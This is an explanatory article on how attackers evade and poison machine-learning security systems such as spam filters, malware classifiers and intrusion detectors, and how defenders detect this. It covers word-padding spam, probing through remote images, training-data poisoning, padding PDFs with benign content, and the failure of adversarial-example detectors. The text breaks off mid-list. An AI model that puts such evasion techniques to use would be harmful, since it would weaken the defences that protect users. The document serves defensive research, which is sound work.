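# Detecting and Measuring Adversarial Deception Against Prediction Systems in Cyberspace

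## Prediction systems that attackers can influence

A prediction system is any system that classifies or forecasts from observed data. Organisations use such systems throughout computer security because nobody could check all the email, files and network traffic by hand. In security, unlike in weather forecasting, some of the data come from people who gain when the prediction is wrong. For example, a spammer writes the message that the spam filter classifies.

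Four systems serve as examples from here on. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail ("ham"). A malware classifier is trained on files already labelled malicious or benign, and predicts whether a new file is malicious. An intrusion detector monitors network traffic or a computer's behaviour and labels each event normal or an intrusion. An exploit forecaster estimates which known software flaws attackers will exploit, so that defenders can decide what to repair first.

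Exploit forecasters are probably the least familiar of these systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), developed by the security organisation FIRST, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given software flaw within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, online mentions of it and public exploit code (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). The developers built version 3 on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts (*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). They retrain the model regularly and refresh the scores daily (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026). Version 5 had a release date of 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, claims a 23% improvement over the previous model in *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

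### From data to action

A statistical spam filter of the kind that Wittel and Wu described in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) takes an email and its headers as its observed data. It breaks them into features, such as words, phrases and details of the sender, and records which features occur, or how often, but not their order. It then computes a score from this record, using how often each feature appeared in past spam and in past legitimate email. The filter compares the score with a threshold, and the mail program uses the result to put the message in the inbox or the junk folder. SpamBayes, a filter that appears in several of the early experiments, has two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure".

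In the simplest Bayesian version, each word contributes one ratio, which states how much more common the word is in spam than in ham:

odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where rᵢ = P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | ham)

Suppose that spam and ham are equally frequent, and that a message contains three words that are each 20 times as common in spam. The odds that it is spam are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. The sender then appends nine words that are each three times as common in ham. Each word divides the odds by 3, which reduces them to 8,000 / 3⁹, or about 0.4 to 1. The filter now rates the message as more likely ham than spam, even though it still contains the whole sales pitch. A word that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1, so adding it doesn't change the odds.

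The other three systems work along the same chain.

| System | Observed data | Score | Usual action | What an attacker can shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Message and headers | How spam-like the message is | Deliver or divert | The message; mail on which the filter retrains |
| Malware classifier | A file | How likely the file is to be malicious | Allow or block | The file; samples that end up in the training collection |
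| Intrusion detector | Network or system events | How unusual or intrusion-like an event is | Ignore, alert or block | The traffic, including traffic from which the detector learns what is normal |
| Exploit forecaster | Facts about a flaw and activity around it | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | Repair now or later | Online mentions, public exploit code, exploitation attempts |

EPSS supplies no labels such as "high" or "low", so each organisation has to choose its own threshold.

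An attacker can interfere with almost every step of a prediction system. Spammers change the observed data by adding words to a message, and they disrupt feature extraction by splitting a telltale word with spaces. They can shift the score indirectly by getting their own messages into the data from which the filter learns word frequencies. They usually cannot change the threshold or the action, although enough false alarms may lead an administrator to switch the system off. Attackers can also learn something about the score by observing the action, for example by checking whether a test message arrived. Sending inputs for this purpose is called probing.

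### Evasion and poisoning

Deception here means evidence that an attacker shapes to move the system's output away from the truth and to the attacker's advantage. Its two main forms differ in timing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides a model's life into a training stage, when it learns, and a deployment stage, when it makes predictions about new cases. Evasion occurs at deployment, when the attacker alters the input that the model evaluates. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data from which the system learns or updates, for instance by inserting samples into the training set or modifying existing ones.

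Evasion is more constrained in security than in the image experiments that made it famous. In those experiments, the attacker changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A malware author doesn't care how the file looks to a person, but the altered file still has to run and do its damage. NIST cites two groups who found that image methods cannot be applied directly to security, because they generate network traffic or programs that could not exist.

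To poison a system, an attacker must be able to influence its training data, and many systems allow this. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point to online learners, which keep training on incoming data. Because these systems are designed to change their predictions over time, an attacker may be able to steer the change, and a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

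*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical poisoning attack that uses harmless messages. Before a campaign to sell watches, a spammer sends messages that contain the words of the sales pitch in a different order and with a different meaning. The filter correctly classifies these messages as legitimate mail (ham) and retrains on them. Because it counts single words, it cannot distinguish them from the sales pitch, so the campaign is then much more likely to get through.

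### The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

In the 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues also introduced the field's standard classification of attacks, which sorts them by three properties. They use "attack" only for attacks on the learning system and "intrusion" for attacks on the computers behind it.

An attack's influence is either causative or exploratory. A causative attack alters training through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and uses other means, such as probing. Specificity ranges from targeted, where the attacker cares about one particular input, to indiscriminate, where the attacker accepts any error of the right kind. The security violation is a loss of integrity if something harmful gets through, or a loss of availability if errors make the system unusable for legitimate purposes.

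The 2010 paper fills the map with spam examples:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Mis-train the filter so that a coming spam campaign passes | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks normal mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise a spam message, for example with less suspicious synonyms | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

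Each cell has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, which makes eight classes.

Data poisoning corresponds to the causative row. Evasion belongs in the exploratory integrity cell, but "exploratory" is broader than evasion, since the 2006 version also includes attempts just to discover how the learner works. The bottom right cell, exploratory availability, is the weakest part of the scheme. The spam filter in the example need not misjudge any message, and Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on learning components are uncommon, because an attacker who wants to cause disruption and has no control over training usually has easier ways to do it. They also give a more relevant hypothetical, in which a system blocks any host that sends intrusions and an attacker forges intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate host.

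The 2006 paper defined an availability violation as causing enough errors of both kinds to make the system useless. By 2010 the term meant denial of service, usually through false positives (harmless inputs flagged as harmful). The later definition is easier to apply because each violation has its own characteristic error. NIST keeps integrity and availability and adds privacy, for attacks that extract information about the model or its training data.

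### Bayesian spam filters in 2004

Spammers were trying all this before researchers had terms for it. In January 2004, Delio (2004) quoted SpamBayes developer Anthony Baxter, who estimated that at least half of the spam he still looked at contained a paragraph or two of random words. Until shortly before then, he had seen one or two such messages a week.

People called the trick "Bayesian poisoning", though most of it was evasion rather than poisoning, and they disagreed about whether it worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter said it worked, while people behind Bayesian filters said it did not. Paul Graham, who had popularised Bayesian filtering, made the best argument that the trick fails. He argued that to outweigh the incriminating words, a spammer needs words that are especially common in the recipient's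 own legitimate mail, such as friends' names, and has no way of knowing them.

Graham-Cumming tested this in 2004 on his own filter, POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Then he gave the attacker feedback. Each message carried a remote image that revealed whether the recipient had received it, and he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. An attacker who sends enough messages can therefore discover the recipient's good words, unless the mail program refuses to load remote images.

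Wittel and Wu found an easier way to get spam past at least one filter, SpamBayes. They added words to one short spam message, producing 1,000 variants for each number of words added. When they added 100 random dictionary words, SpamBayes classified none of the variants as ham, though it rated 978 "unsure". When they added 100 common English words, it classified 943 as ham. Training SpamBayes on the original message beforehand reduced that number only to 735. Another filter, CRM114, caught every variant in every test.

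The test used only one base message, with minimal headers, and Graham-Cumming reports critics' objection that real filters rely heavily on header information. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reran the test on the SpamBayes mailing list and got results he called worse. With 50 common words, 319 variants passed as ham, where Wittel and Wu had seen none. His base message started from a score of 0.93, against 1.0 in the original test, so its score didn't have to drop as far to pass. The exact counts probably don't generalize to other messages, but the rerun found the same weakness.

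In the same years, Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested poisoning in the strict sense. They added common words to the spam on which a filter trained, so that the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming reports that the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. His own later attempt was far less efficient. He targeted a filter that retrained on every message it received, and flooded it with one-word spam messages to dilute what it had learned about real spam words. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

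In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues overturned that verdict by showing that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. In Graham-Cumming's flood, attack messages had made up about 97% of the mail passing through the filter. The aims also differed, as he wanted spam delivered, while the 2008 attacks made the filter block legitimate mail.

### What the attacker knows

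Information made the difference between Graham-Cumming's failure and his success in 2004. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between; one might know which features the system uses but not its parameters. The white-box assumption is strong, and researchers use it to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Barreno and colleagues likewise treat the learning algorithm as common knowledge, which is standard practice in security because a defence that works only while its design is secret is unreliable.

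An adaptive attacker knows or learns of the defence and changes tactics to defeat it. Developers usually evaluate a prediction system by setting aside a fixed collection of cases with known answers and counting the system's errors on them. The count predicts future performance only if future cases resemble the collection, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity. Adaptive attackers deliberately violate this assumption, so a malware classifier that catches 99% of last year's evasive files may not catch 99% of this year's.

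Testing a defence against one known attack can give too much confidence in it, because attackers switch to methods the test left out. NIST describes a history of published defences that performed well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave an example in a talk that appears in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*. His group hardened a classifier for malicious PDF files by retraining it on the output of an evasion tool called EvadeML. They then wrote a new attack that exploited a bug in the software's feature extraction, and it defeated the hardened classifier. The new attack failed against another classifier, which they had hardened using simulated changes that left the few features tied to the malicious function unchanged.

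Adaptive attackers also have limits. Every disguise takes effort, and some disguises make the attack less effective. For example, spam sells less when its author has obscured it beyond recognition.

### Detection rate, false alarms and the base rate

Defenders may add a deception detector, separate from the predictor it protects, that flags inputs, data or behaviour as probably deceptive. Four quantities measure its performance, and they also apply to a spam filter or malware classifier, with "malicious" in place of "deceptive".

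- The detection rate is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are deceptive.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are deceptive, before anyone consults a detector.

Take 10,000 files, of which 100 are deceptive, so that the base rate is 1%. A detector catches 80% of the deceptive files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That gives 80 correct alarms and 99 false ones (1% of 9,900). Of the 179 alarms, 80 are right, a precision of 45%. The detector errs on only one honest file in a hundred, and still most of its alarms are wrong, because honest files are so much more numerous. In general, with detection rate d, false alarm rate f and base rate b:

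precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The formula shows that cutting false alarms improves precision more than catching more attacks does. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% increases precision only to 50%, while keeping it at 80% and cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases precision to 89%. Wenke Lee, who moderated the panel in the National Academies volume, put false positives first among his lessons from applying machine learning to security.

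Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is nearly useless here. The detector in the example classifies 98.8% of the files correctly, which is less than the 99% a detector would get by never raising an alarm.

Precision also changes between settings because it depends on how common bad messages are. Before Graham-Cumming attacked the filter in his 2006 experiment, it caught 99.80% of spam and wrongly flagged 0.06% of ham. A third of his mail was spam, so nearly every alarm was correct. If only one message in 10,000 were bad, the same two rates would make six out of seven alarms false.

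An attacker can change these numbers without altering the detector. Suppose an attacker notices that one of the 20 missed deceptive files got through and sends out 900 more copies of it. The detector still catches 80 deceptive files, but there are now 1,000, so its detection rate drops from 80% to 8%.

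## What counts as deceiving a prediction system

A spam filter can misclassify a message because someone tricked it, or because of a bug, a mislabelled training example or bad luck. Four conditions distinguish deception from the other causes.

- **Control:** the attacker controls some of the evidence that reaches the system.
- **Purpose:** the attacker shapes this evidence because of its effect on the system.
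- **Effect:** the output moves away from what undistorted evidence would have given.
- **Gain:** the attacker prefers the new output.

Undistorted evidence is what the system would have received if the attacker had not tried to influence it. In evasion, this is the file or message without the disguise, and in poisoning, it is the training data without the attacker's contributions. Researchers who run an attack have both versions and can compare the system's outputs. Defenders usually see only the distorted version, so they have to estimate the effect of the distortion. Sometimes no undistorted version exists, because the malware author planned the disguise from the start.

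An attempt at deception requires control and purpose, and a successful one also requires the effect and the gain. If an attacker disguises a file that the classifier would have missed anyway, the file gets through, but the deception does not succeed because the disguise has no effect. A detection rate can depend on whether it counts all attempts or only successes. Suppose that attackers disguise 100 files and 40 of them fool the classifier. If a deception detector flags 50 of the 100, including 10 of the 40 that fooled the classifier, its detection rate is 50% for all attempts and 25% for successes.

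### Lies, true facts and induced uncertainty

Military writers already had part of this definition. In *Deception 101*, a primer published by the US Army War College, Caddell (2004) writes that deception is intentional and that its purpose is to gain an advantage. Both criteria concern the deceiver's plan, so a trick that fools nobody still counts. Caddell illustrates the role of intent with the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that John F. Kennedy's campaign used against Richard Nixon in 1960. The gap did not exist, but the same claim would be misinformation if Kennedy believed it and disinformation if he knew it was false.

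Caddell also separates fabrication, which presents false information as true, from manipulation, which uses technically true information but leaves something out or places it in a misleading context. For example, during the gasoline shortages of the 1970s, some carmakers advertised how far their inefficient cars could travel on one tank without mentioning that the tanks were larger. In email, a forged sender address is a fabrication, while the ordinary English words that spammers append to a sales pitch are closer to manipulation because they are not false.

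Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, lists deception as one of several things that can spoil a prediction. An analyst who wants to forecast what a malware sample will do may have a buggy tool, choose an unsuitable method, or mistype 0x00BA as 0x00AB. The environment may also contain something nobody knew about. Or the adversary may create uncertainty on purpose. Borrowing from intelligence analysis, Roque calls this induced uncertainty, as opposed to the inherent uncertainty of any complicated situation.

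The cause of uncertainty matters because the usual remedy is to collect more data. Random measurement errors tend to cancel out over many readings. Errors caused by deception may not, because, as *Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016) points out, someone designed the deception and can manipulate the additional data too. For example, retraining a filter on ten times as much mail from a poisoner gives it ten times as much poisoned data.

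Roque arranges deception in a two-by-two table according to whether the deceiver reveals or conceals something, and whether that thing is a fact or a fiction. His examples are mostly defensive, such as honeypots (decoy computers that attract intruders). The same table works for attackers:

| | Fact | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Put genuinely harmless content in a malicious file | Send fake network traffic |
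| Conceal | Remove a true record of the intrusion | Hide the signs that the fake traffic is fake |

Revealing a fact can be part of a deception because, as Roque notes, it builds credibility. A deception detector therefore cannot work just by looking for false statements.

Deception can make a system uncertain without producing a particular wrong answer. Caddell describes an older distinction between deception that increases ambiguity and deception that leads the target to one specific false belief. Wittel and Wu increased ambiguity by adding random dictionary words to spam, and SpamBayes rated nearly all the altered messages "unsure". This satisfies the effect condition, because the filter would otherwise have called the messages spam. The spammer gains only if someone reads the "unsure" folder.

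### Hard cases

Suppose a faulty network sensor drops packets, so an intrusion detector misses an attack. The intruder benefits, but nobody shaped the evidence, so this is an honest error. It would be deception if the intruder had flooded the sensor to make it drop packets. In an intermediate case, the intruder learns that the sensor is broken and chooses that route into the network, exploiting the error without causing it. The sensor's readings could be identical in all three cases.

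A firm that edits its emails to pass a spam filter is a harder case for the definition. For example, a shop's customers might ask for its newsletter, but the filter keeps blocking it, so the shop removes the capital letters and the word "free" until it arrives. The shop controls the message, edits it because of the filter, changes the filter's output and gains from the change. This meets all four conditions as written, even though the edits corrected the filter's error.

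The effect condition therefore has to mention the truth. If x is the undistorted evidence, x′ the shaped evidence, f(x) the system's output and y the correct answer, then a deceptive effect requires

error(f(x′), y) > error(f(x), y)

For poisoning, the comparison is between a system trained on the distorted data and one trained on the undistorted data. Under this amendment, editing the newsletter is not deception, but making the same edits to a message that nobody asked for is. Strategic classification is the study of how people learn what a rule rewards and adapt to it. Some adaptations change the thing the rule is meant to measure, as when the shop stops mailing people who never signed up, while others change only the appearance. The amendment doesn't settle every case, because "correct" depends on what the filter is for, and two recipients may disagree about whether the same newsletter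 is spam.

An attacker can also deceive a prediction system without changing the attack itself, by sending fake network traffic alongside it. At the National Academies workshop, Wenke Lee described how his team fooled a machine-learning model for detecting worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The team sent a fake flow of traffic in addition to the real attack, which in effect manipulated the model's training data. Someone who inspected only the worm's own packets would find no disguise. The right way to identify the deception is to compare the model with one that never trained on the fake flow.

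When an attacker pads a malicious file with harmless content, every added piece may be exactly what it appears to be. Vorobeychik told the same workshop about an attack called Mimicry, which adds benign-looking content to a part of a PDF file that PDF readers don't read. The classifier counts this content, but the victim never sees it. The attacker's purpose is fairly easy to infer, because the padding only affects software that inspects the file. It would be harder to infer if the attacker had hidden malicious code inside a working game. The game's code also makes the file harder to classify, but the attacker may have included it only because people install games. That would deceive the user, but it would count as deceiving the classifier only if the attacker had also chosen the game for its effect on the classifier's score.

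Concealing facts from a prediction system isn't always deception. Caddell counts hiding one's real intentions and capabilities from an adversary as "passive" deception, and Roque lists cryptography as a way to conceal facts. But a company that encrypts its traffic for privacy isn't trying to affect an intrusion detector's output. The output doesn't have to be wrong either, since the detector can report that it couldn't read the traffic. Encryption becomes deception when an intruder uses it because the detector treats unreadable traffic as safe.

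### Half-truths

A predictor that only ever receives true facts can still end up badly wrong. Suppose that a program forecasts whether an intruder will steal data from a company tomorrow. One of its inputs is whether a new administrator account appeared overnight, which happens on 1% of nights. If such an account appeared, the chance of theft is 90%, and otherwise it is 5%. Tonight an intruder creates an account and then erases that part of the log, so that the input is blank. (Changing it to "no" would be a fabrication.) The program treats the blank as an accident and fills it in with the usual frequencies:

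0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.059

The forecast falls from 90% to about 6%, although the log contains no false entry. The error arises because the program treats entries as equally likely to go missing whatever they record. Suppose it instead accounted for intruders always erasing this entry, and for the entry otherwise going missing by accident on 2% of nights. A blank would then be evidence that an account had appeared. The probability of that would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%, and the forecast would also be about 34%. By contrast, a company that deletes all its logs after 30 days conceals facts without selecting them, so its blanks are not evidence of this kind.

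*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies this kind of attack in general. Its model starts with a list of independent yes-or-no facts, each with a known probability of being true. The attacker sees all of them and may hide up to k. The predictor, not suspecting that anyone chose what to hide, then applies Bayes' rule to the visible facts to forecast a second list that depends on the first. The attacker wants to move this forecast either as far as possible from the one that full information would give, or as close as possible to some chosen false picture.

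Their main theorem is that hiding facts can distort the forecast as much as the measure of distance allows. To prove it, they construct networks in which the expected distortion approaches that maximum as the number of facts grows. In an example with 1,000 facts, each fact is a warning sign that is present with probability 0.69%, and an attack follows if at least one sign is present. Before looking at any evidence, the predictor puts the chance of an attack at 99.9%, because at least one of the 1,000 signs is very likely to be present. On a typical day about seven are. If the attacker hides exactly those seven, the predictor sees 993 absent signs and seven blanks, each of which is very unlikely to be a warning on its own. It calculates the probability that all seven are absent as 0.9931⁷, or 95%. Its forecast of an attack that is certain to come therefore drops to 5%, which is far worse than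 its forecast with no evidence.

The theorem is about networks built to be vulnerable. In a system whose inputs overlap, the remaining facts might reveal the hidden ones. The theorem also assumes a predictor that ignores the possibility of an attacker. Estornell and colleagues defend that assumption with examples such as automated trading programs, which learned from the public list of buy and sell orders and proved vulnerable to people who placed fake orders.

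Estornell and colleagues also ask how hard it is for the attacker to find the best facts to hide. In general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee a choice within even a polynomial factor of the best. When each forecast depends only on how many of its relevant facts are true, an efficient algorithm comes within a factor of n of the best choice, where n is the number of variables. They report that combining this algorithm with a rule of thumb worked well in experiments. When the dependence is linear, an attacker can find the best choice efficiently. The hardness result shouldn't reassure defenders much, because it concerns the worst case, and an attacker like the intruder with the new administrator account, who knew at once which entry to erase, rarely needs the best possible choice.

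### Concept drift and how to detect it

A prediction system's evidence also changes when nobody is deceiving it. Concept drift is any change over time in the data or in its relation to the truth, whatever the cause. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three changes that security researchers usually group under this name. Some features may become more or less common, as when apps start to call a certain system function more often. The share of malicious cases may rise or fall. Or the same features may come to mean something different, for instance when a new malware family has exactly the features of harmless apps.

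Detecting drift from a system's error rate requires the correct answers. For malware, these typically arrive late, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore uses methods that need only the data. These methods compare a recent batch of files with an older reference batch and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount.

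Conformal evaluation works on one prediction at a time. Jordaney and colleagues introduced it for malware in 2017 with a system called Transcend, and Barbero and colleagues developed it into Transcendent. It requires a calibration set of examples with known labels and a nonconformity score, which measures how unlike the earlier examples of a class a new example is. Suppose that the classifier labels a new app benign:

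1. The evaluator computes the new app's nonconformity score relative to known benign apps.
2. It counts how many benign apps in the calibration set have a score at least as high. If 20 out of 1,000 do, the app's p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02.
3. It compares the p-value with a threshold for the benign class. If the threshold is 0.10, it rejects the prediction and sends the app to quarantine for an analyst or another tool to examine.

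A p-value of 0.02 means that few known benign apps are as unusual as this one, so the label "benign" deserves little trust. It doesn't mean that the app is 98% likely to be malicious. Barbero and colleagues used the calibration data to choose the thresholds that gave the best results on accepted predictions while rejecting fewer than 15% of predictions.

The tests used about 259,000 Android apps from five years, with 2014 for training and the rest for month-by-month testing. The classifier alone became worse than random guessing in under a year. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.48 over the four test years. The score was 0.83 on the predictions that one evaluator accepted and 0.95 on those that another accepted. When predictions were rejected based on the classifier's own probabilities, it was only 0.53 in both setups. The method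 rejected about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 that an average company can label according to an earlier estimate.

This is better evidence than the original test of Transcend, which simulated drift by joining two different malware collections. Barbero and colleagues found that the gap between training and test malware in that test was more than three times as large as in their own data. The larger gap made drifting examples easier to spot in the original test.

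Researchers have since extended the approach. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists CADE, which detects drifting samples and explains what is new about them, and Dream, which does the same for Android and bases its explanations on an app's behaviour. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal evaluation to intrusion detection and retrains the model whenever the evaluation signals drift. Barrett and colleagues recorded traffic from ten household devices under simulated attacks, then tested the system on later recordings that included a new attack. The scores were almost perfect, even with one evaluator that never triggered retraining, so the test was probably too easy to show that the alarms helped. Most of the attacks tried to overwhelm a device with traffic, and they list robustness against adversaries as an open problem.

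Conformal evaluation can also miss deception. A common nonconformity score for a linear classifier is closeness to the boundary between the two classes. If an attacker pushes a malicious file far onto the benign side, the file looks typical and receives a high p-value. FIRCE's score depends on the model's confidence and has the same weakness. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which is about classifiers that screen the inputs of language models, mentions a documented case in which a small drift ruined accuracy while confidence stayed high.

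### Drift alarms and intent

Harmless and hostile causes can change data in the same way, so a drift alarm, which depends only on the data, cannot by itself establish that an attack has occurred. Barrett and colleagues name firmware updates, new user behaviour and new attacks as causes of drift in network traffic. *Online Shift Detection* adds a related problem from its own test data, where the alarm responds to a higher share of harmful prompts as well as to new wording, so it could go off when more attackers use old methods.

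Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact:

odds that a change is hostile, given an alarm = prior odds × P(alarm | hostile change) / P(alarm | harmless change)

If one change in 20 is hostile and the alarm is equally sensitive to hostile and harmless changes, the probability that a change is hostile is still one in 20 after an alarm. The probability could even fall, because attackers, unlike software vendors, try to avoid notice. If hostile changes set off the alarm half as often as harmless ones, it drops to about 2.6%.

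The number of alarms is no better a guide, because it depends on how the system groups network connections. In one of Barrett and colleagues' tests, the system recalibrated 3,133 times when it examined connections one by one, but on the same traffic it recalibrated 60 times when it examined them in groups of 100 and 7 times when it adjusted the group size automatically.

However, some evidence suggests that an alarm can help identify its cause if the attack leaves a recognisable trace. *USAD* (2026) tested whether statistics on batches of images could distinguish a harmless shift (a newer collection of similar photographs) from a standard attack that alters pixels. The statistics flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless batches and all of the attacked ones. But the test covered only one mild shift and one known attack, so it is weak evidence about malware whose author adapts to the detector.

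The absence of an alarm proves even less, because common detectors miss drift that follows certain patterns, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. Attackers can also target the drift detector, although *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found that in some cases, attacks that worked on the malware classifier worked poorly on the drift detector. An innocent explanation for drift does not rule out an attack, because both can happen at once. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject poisoned examples during a genuine change, which slows the system's adaptation to it.

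*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three signs of adversarial drift that can serve as evidence of intent: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the classifier in use, and the change is aimed at defeating that classifier.

Defenders can check the first mark once they have labels. In the Android study, evaluators rejected more of the malware as the classifier's performance fell, while the rejection rate for benign apps stayed fairly stable. This pattern fits adversarial drift, but malware also changes because its developers add functions or adapt it to new environments. The mark can also miss poisoning, such as the harmless messages about watches that a spammer sends before a sales campaign.

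A change that depends on the classifier is stronger evidence of deception. Firmware updates don't track the features that a particular malware classifier weights most heavily, nor do they change course each time the defender retrains it. Records of probing would strengthen the case. Lee described attackers who send test packets, note which ones get through and then add noise to make an attack resemble the accepted traffic. A run of near-identical test inputs shortly before the drift would be hard to explain innocently, as would changes that serve no purpose except to mislead the classifier, like the PDF content that no reader opens. If such a pattern is 30 times as common in hostile changes as in harmless ones, it raises the probability in the earlier example from 5% to about 61%.

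Defenders can also experiment. They might secretly change which features the classifier uses and see whether those features change in new malware. Roque describes a similar wartime experiment. Before the Battle of Midway, US naval intelligence suspected that "AF" in intercepted messages meant Midway. It ordered the base by undersea cable to report a water supply problem over unencrypted radio. A few days later, an intercepted message showed that the enemy believed AF had a water problem. Roque adds that the enemy might have known the Americans were reading its messages and sent that message to deceive them. Malware authors who notice a defender's experiment could likewise leave their files unchanged until it is over.

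## Detecting a manipulated input

Drift detectors compare large numbers of inputs over time, but a mail server has to decide about each attachment as it arrives. It needs a detector that examines a single input and estimates whether somebody has altered it to fool the classifier. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples, and most work on detecting them has used image classifiers.

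The detector usually works alongside the predictor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) describes how the two combine for Android malware. A malware classifier labels each app, and a deception detector gives it a suspicion score. The classifier's label stands unless it labels the app harmless and the suspicion score is above a threshold.

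### Four ways to flag an altered input

The most direct method is to train a second classifier to tell altered inputs from originals. A developer runs a known attack on the training inputs, labels the originals "honest" and the results "altered", and trains the classifier on both. Some versions instead add "altered" as an extra class to the original classifier. Others give the second classifier the original classifier's intermediate values instead of the raw input. All of these versions assume that future attacks will leave the same traces as the attacks in the training set. The second classifier is also a prediction system, so an attacker may be able to fool both classifiers at once.

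Statistical methods don't need examples of attacks. They measure how far an input lies from honest data, on the assumption that altered inputs end up where honest ones are rare. Kernel density estimation, for instance, starts from the internal representation h(x) that a neural network computes for an input x. It compares h(x) with the representations of the n training examples that carry the label the network has just given to x:

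density(x) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here s runs over those training examples and σ sets the scale. A training example at a distance of σ/2 adds 0.78 to the sum, while one at 2σ adds only 0.02, so the density is high only if the input has close neighbours. The detector flags inputs whose density falls below a threshold.

Conformal evaluation relies on much the same assumption, which can fail in two ways. A legitimate file may be unusual, for example if it is a program that a company wrote for its own use, and an attacker may make a malicious file more typical by padding it with harmless content.

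Another method classifies the input, removes fine detail (by blurring an image, for example), classifies the result, and raises an alarm if the two predictions differ by more than a set amount. If a malware classifier gives a file a 10% chance of being malicious before simplification and 85% after, the first prediction depended on details that the simplification removed. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a version that compresses the input's features and classifies the compressed sample. The method assumes that simplification removes the attacker's changes but keeps the evidence for the true class. This is plausible for faint changes to pixels, but less so for a malicious file padded with large amounts of ordinary content.

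It is also possible to disturb the network and leave the input alone. A detector based on dropout switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction about 30 times and measures the disagreement:

U(x) = average of ‖output‖² − ‖average output‖²

If every run gives the same output, U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0), meaning certainly harmless, and half give (0, 1), meaning certainly malicious, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The assumption is that honest inputs get the same label whichever parts are turned off.

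An abstaining classifier combines prediction and detection in one component. Besides the ordinary labels, it can output ⊥, meaning "reject". It might, for instance, reject any input whose label would change after a small alteration. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) counts two kinds of error for such a classifier: rejecting an unaltered input, and accepting an input but giving it the wrong label. Rejecting an altered input is not an error. Without a penalty for rejecting unaltered inputs, a classifier could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Abstaining works well only if most unaltered inputs lie far from the boundary between classes, so that the classifier can reject inputs near the boundary without rejecting many unaltered ones.

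### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, after many attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, researchers were turning to detection as the easier task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers of the previous year, using the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

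They tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector, with all its parameters. The limited-knowledge test is informative only if a detector stops the zero-knowledge attacker but fails against the perfect-knowledge one, because otherwise its result can be predicted from the other two tests.

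For each attack, they recorded how often it succeeded and how much the attacker had to change the image. The second measure matters because even a detector that never stops an attack could be useful if it forced attackers to make changes that people would notice.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers had believed even against zero-knowledge attackers, because the developers had tested them on weak attacks. Perfect-knowledge attackers defeated all ten. Five detectors did not make the attack any harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made it harder only on simple data. These five examples cover most of the methods:

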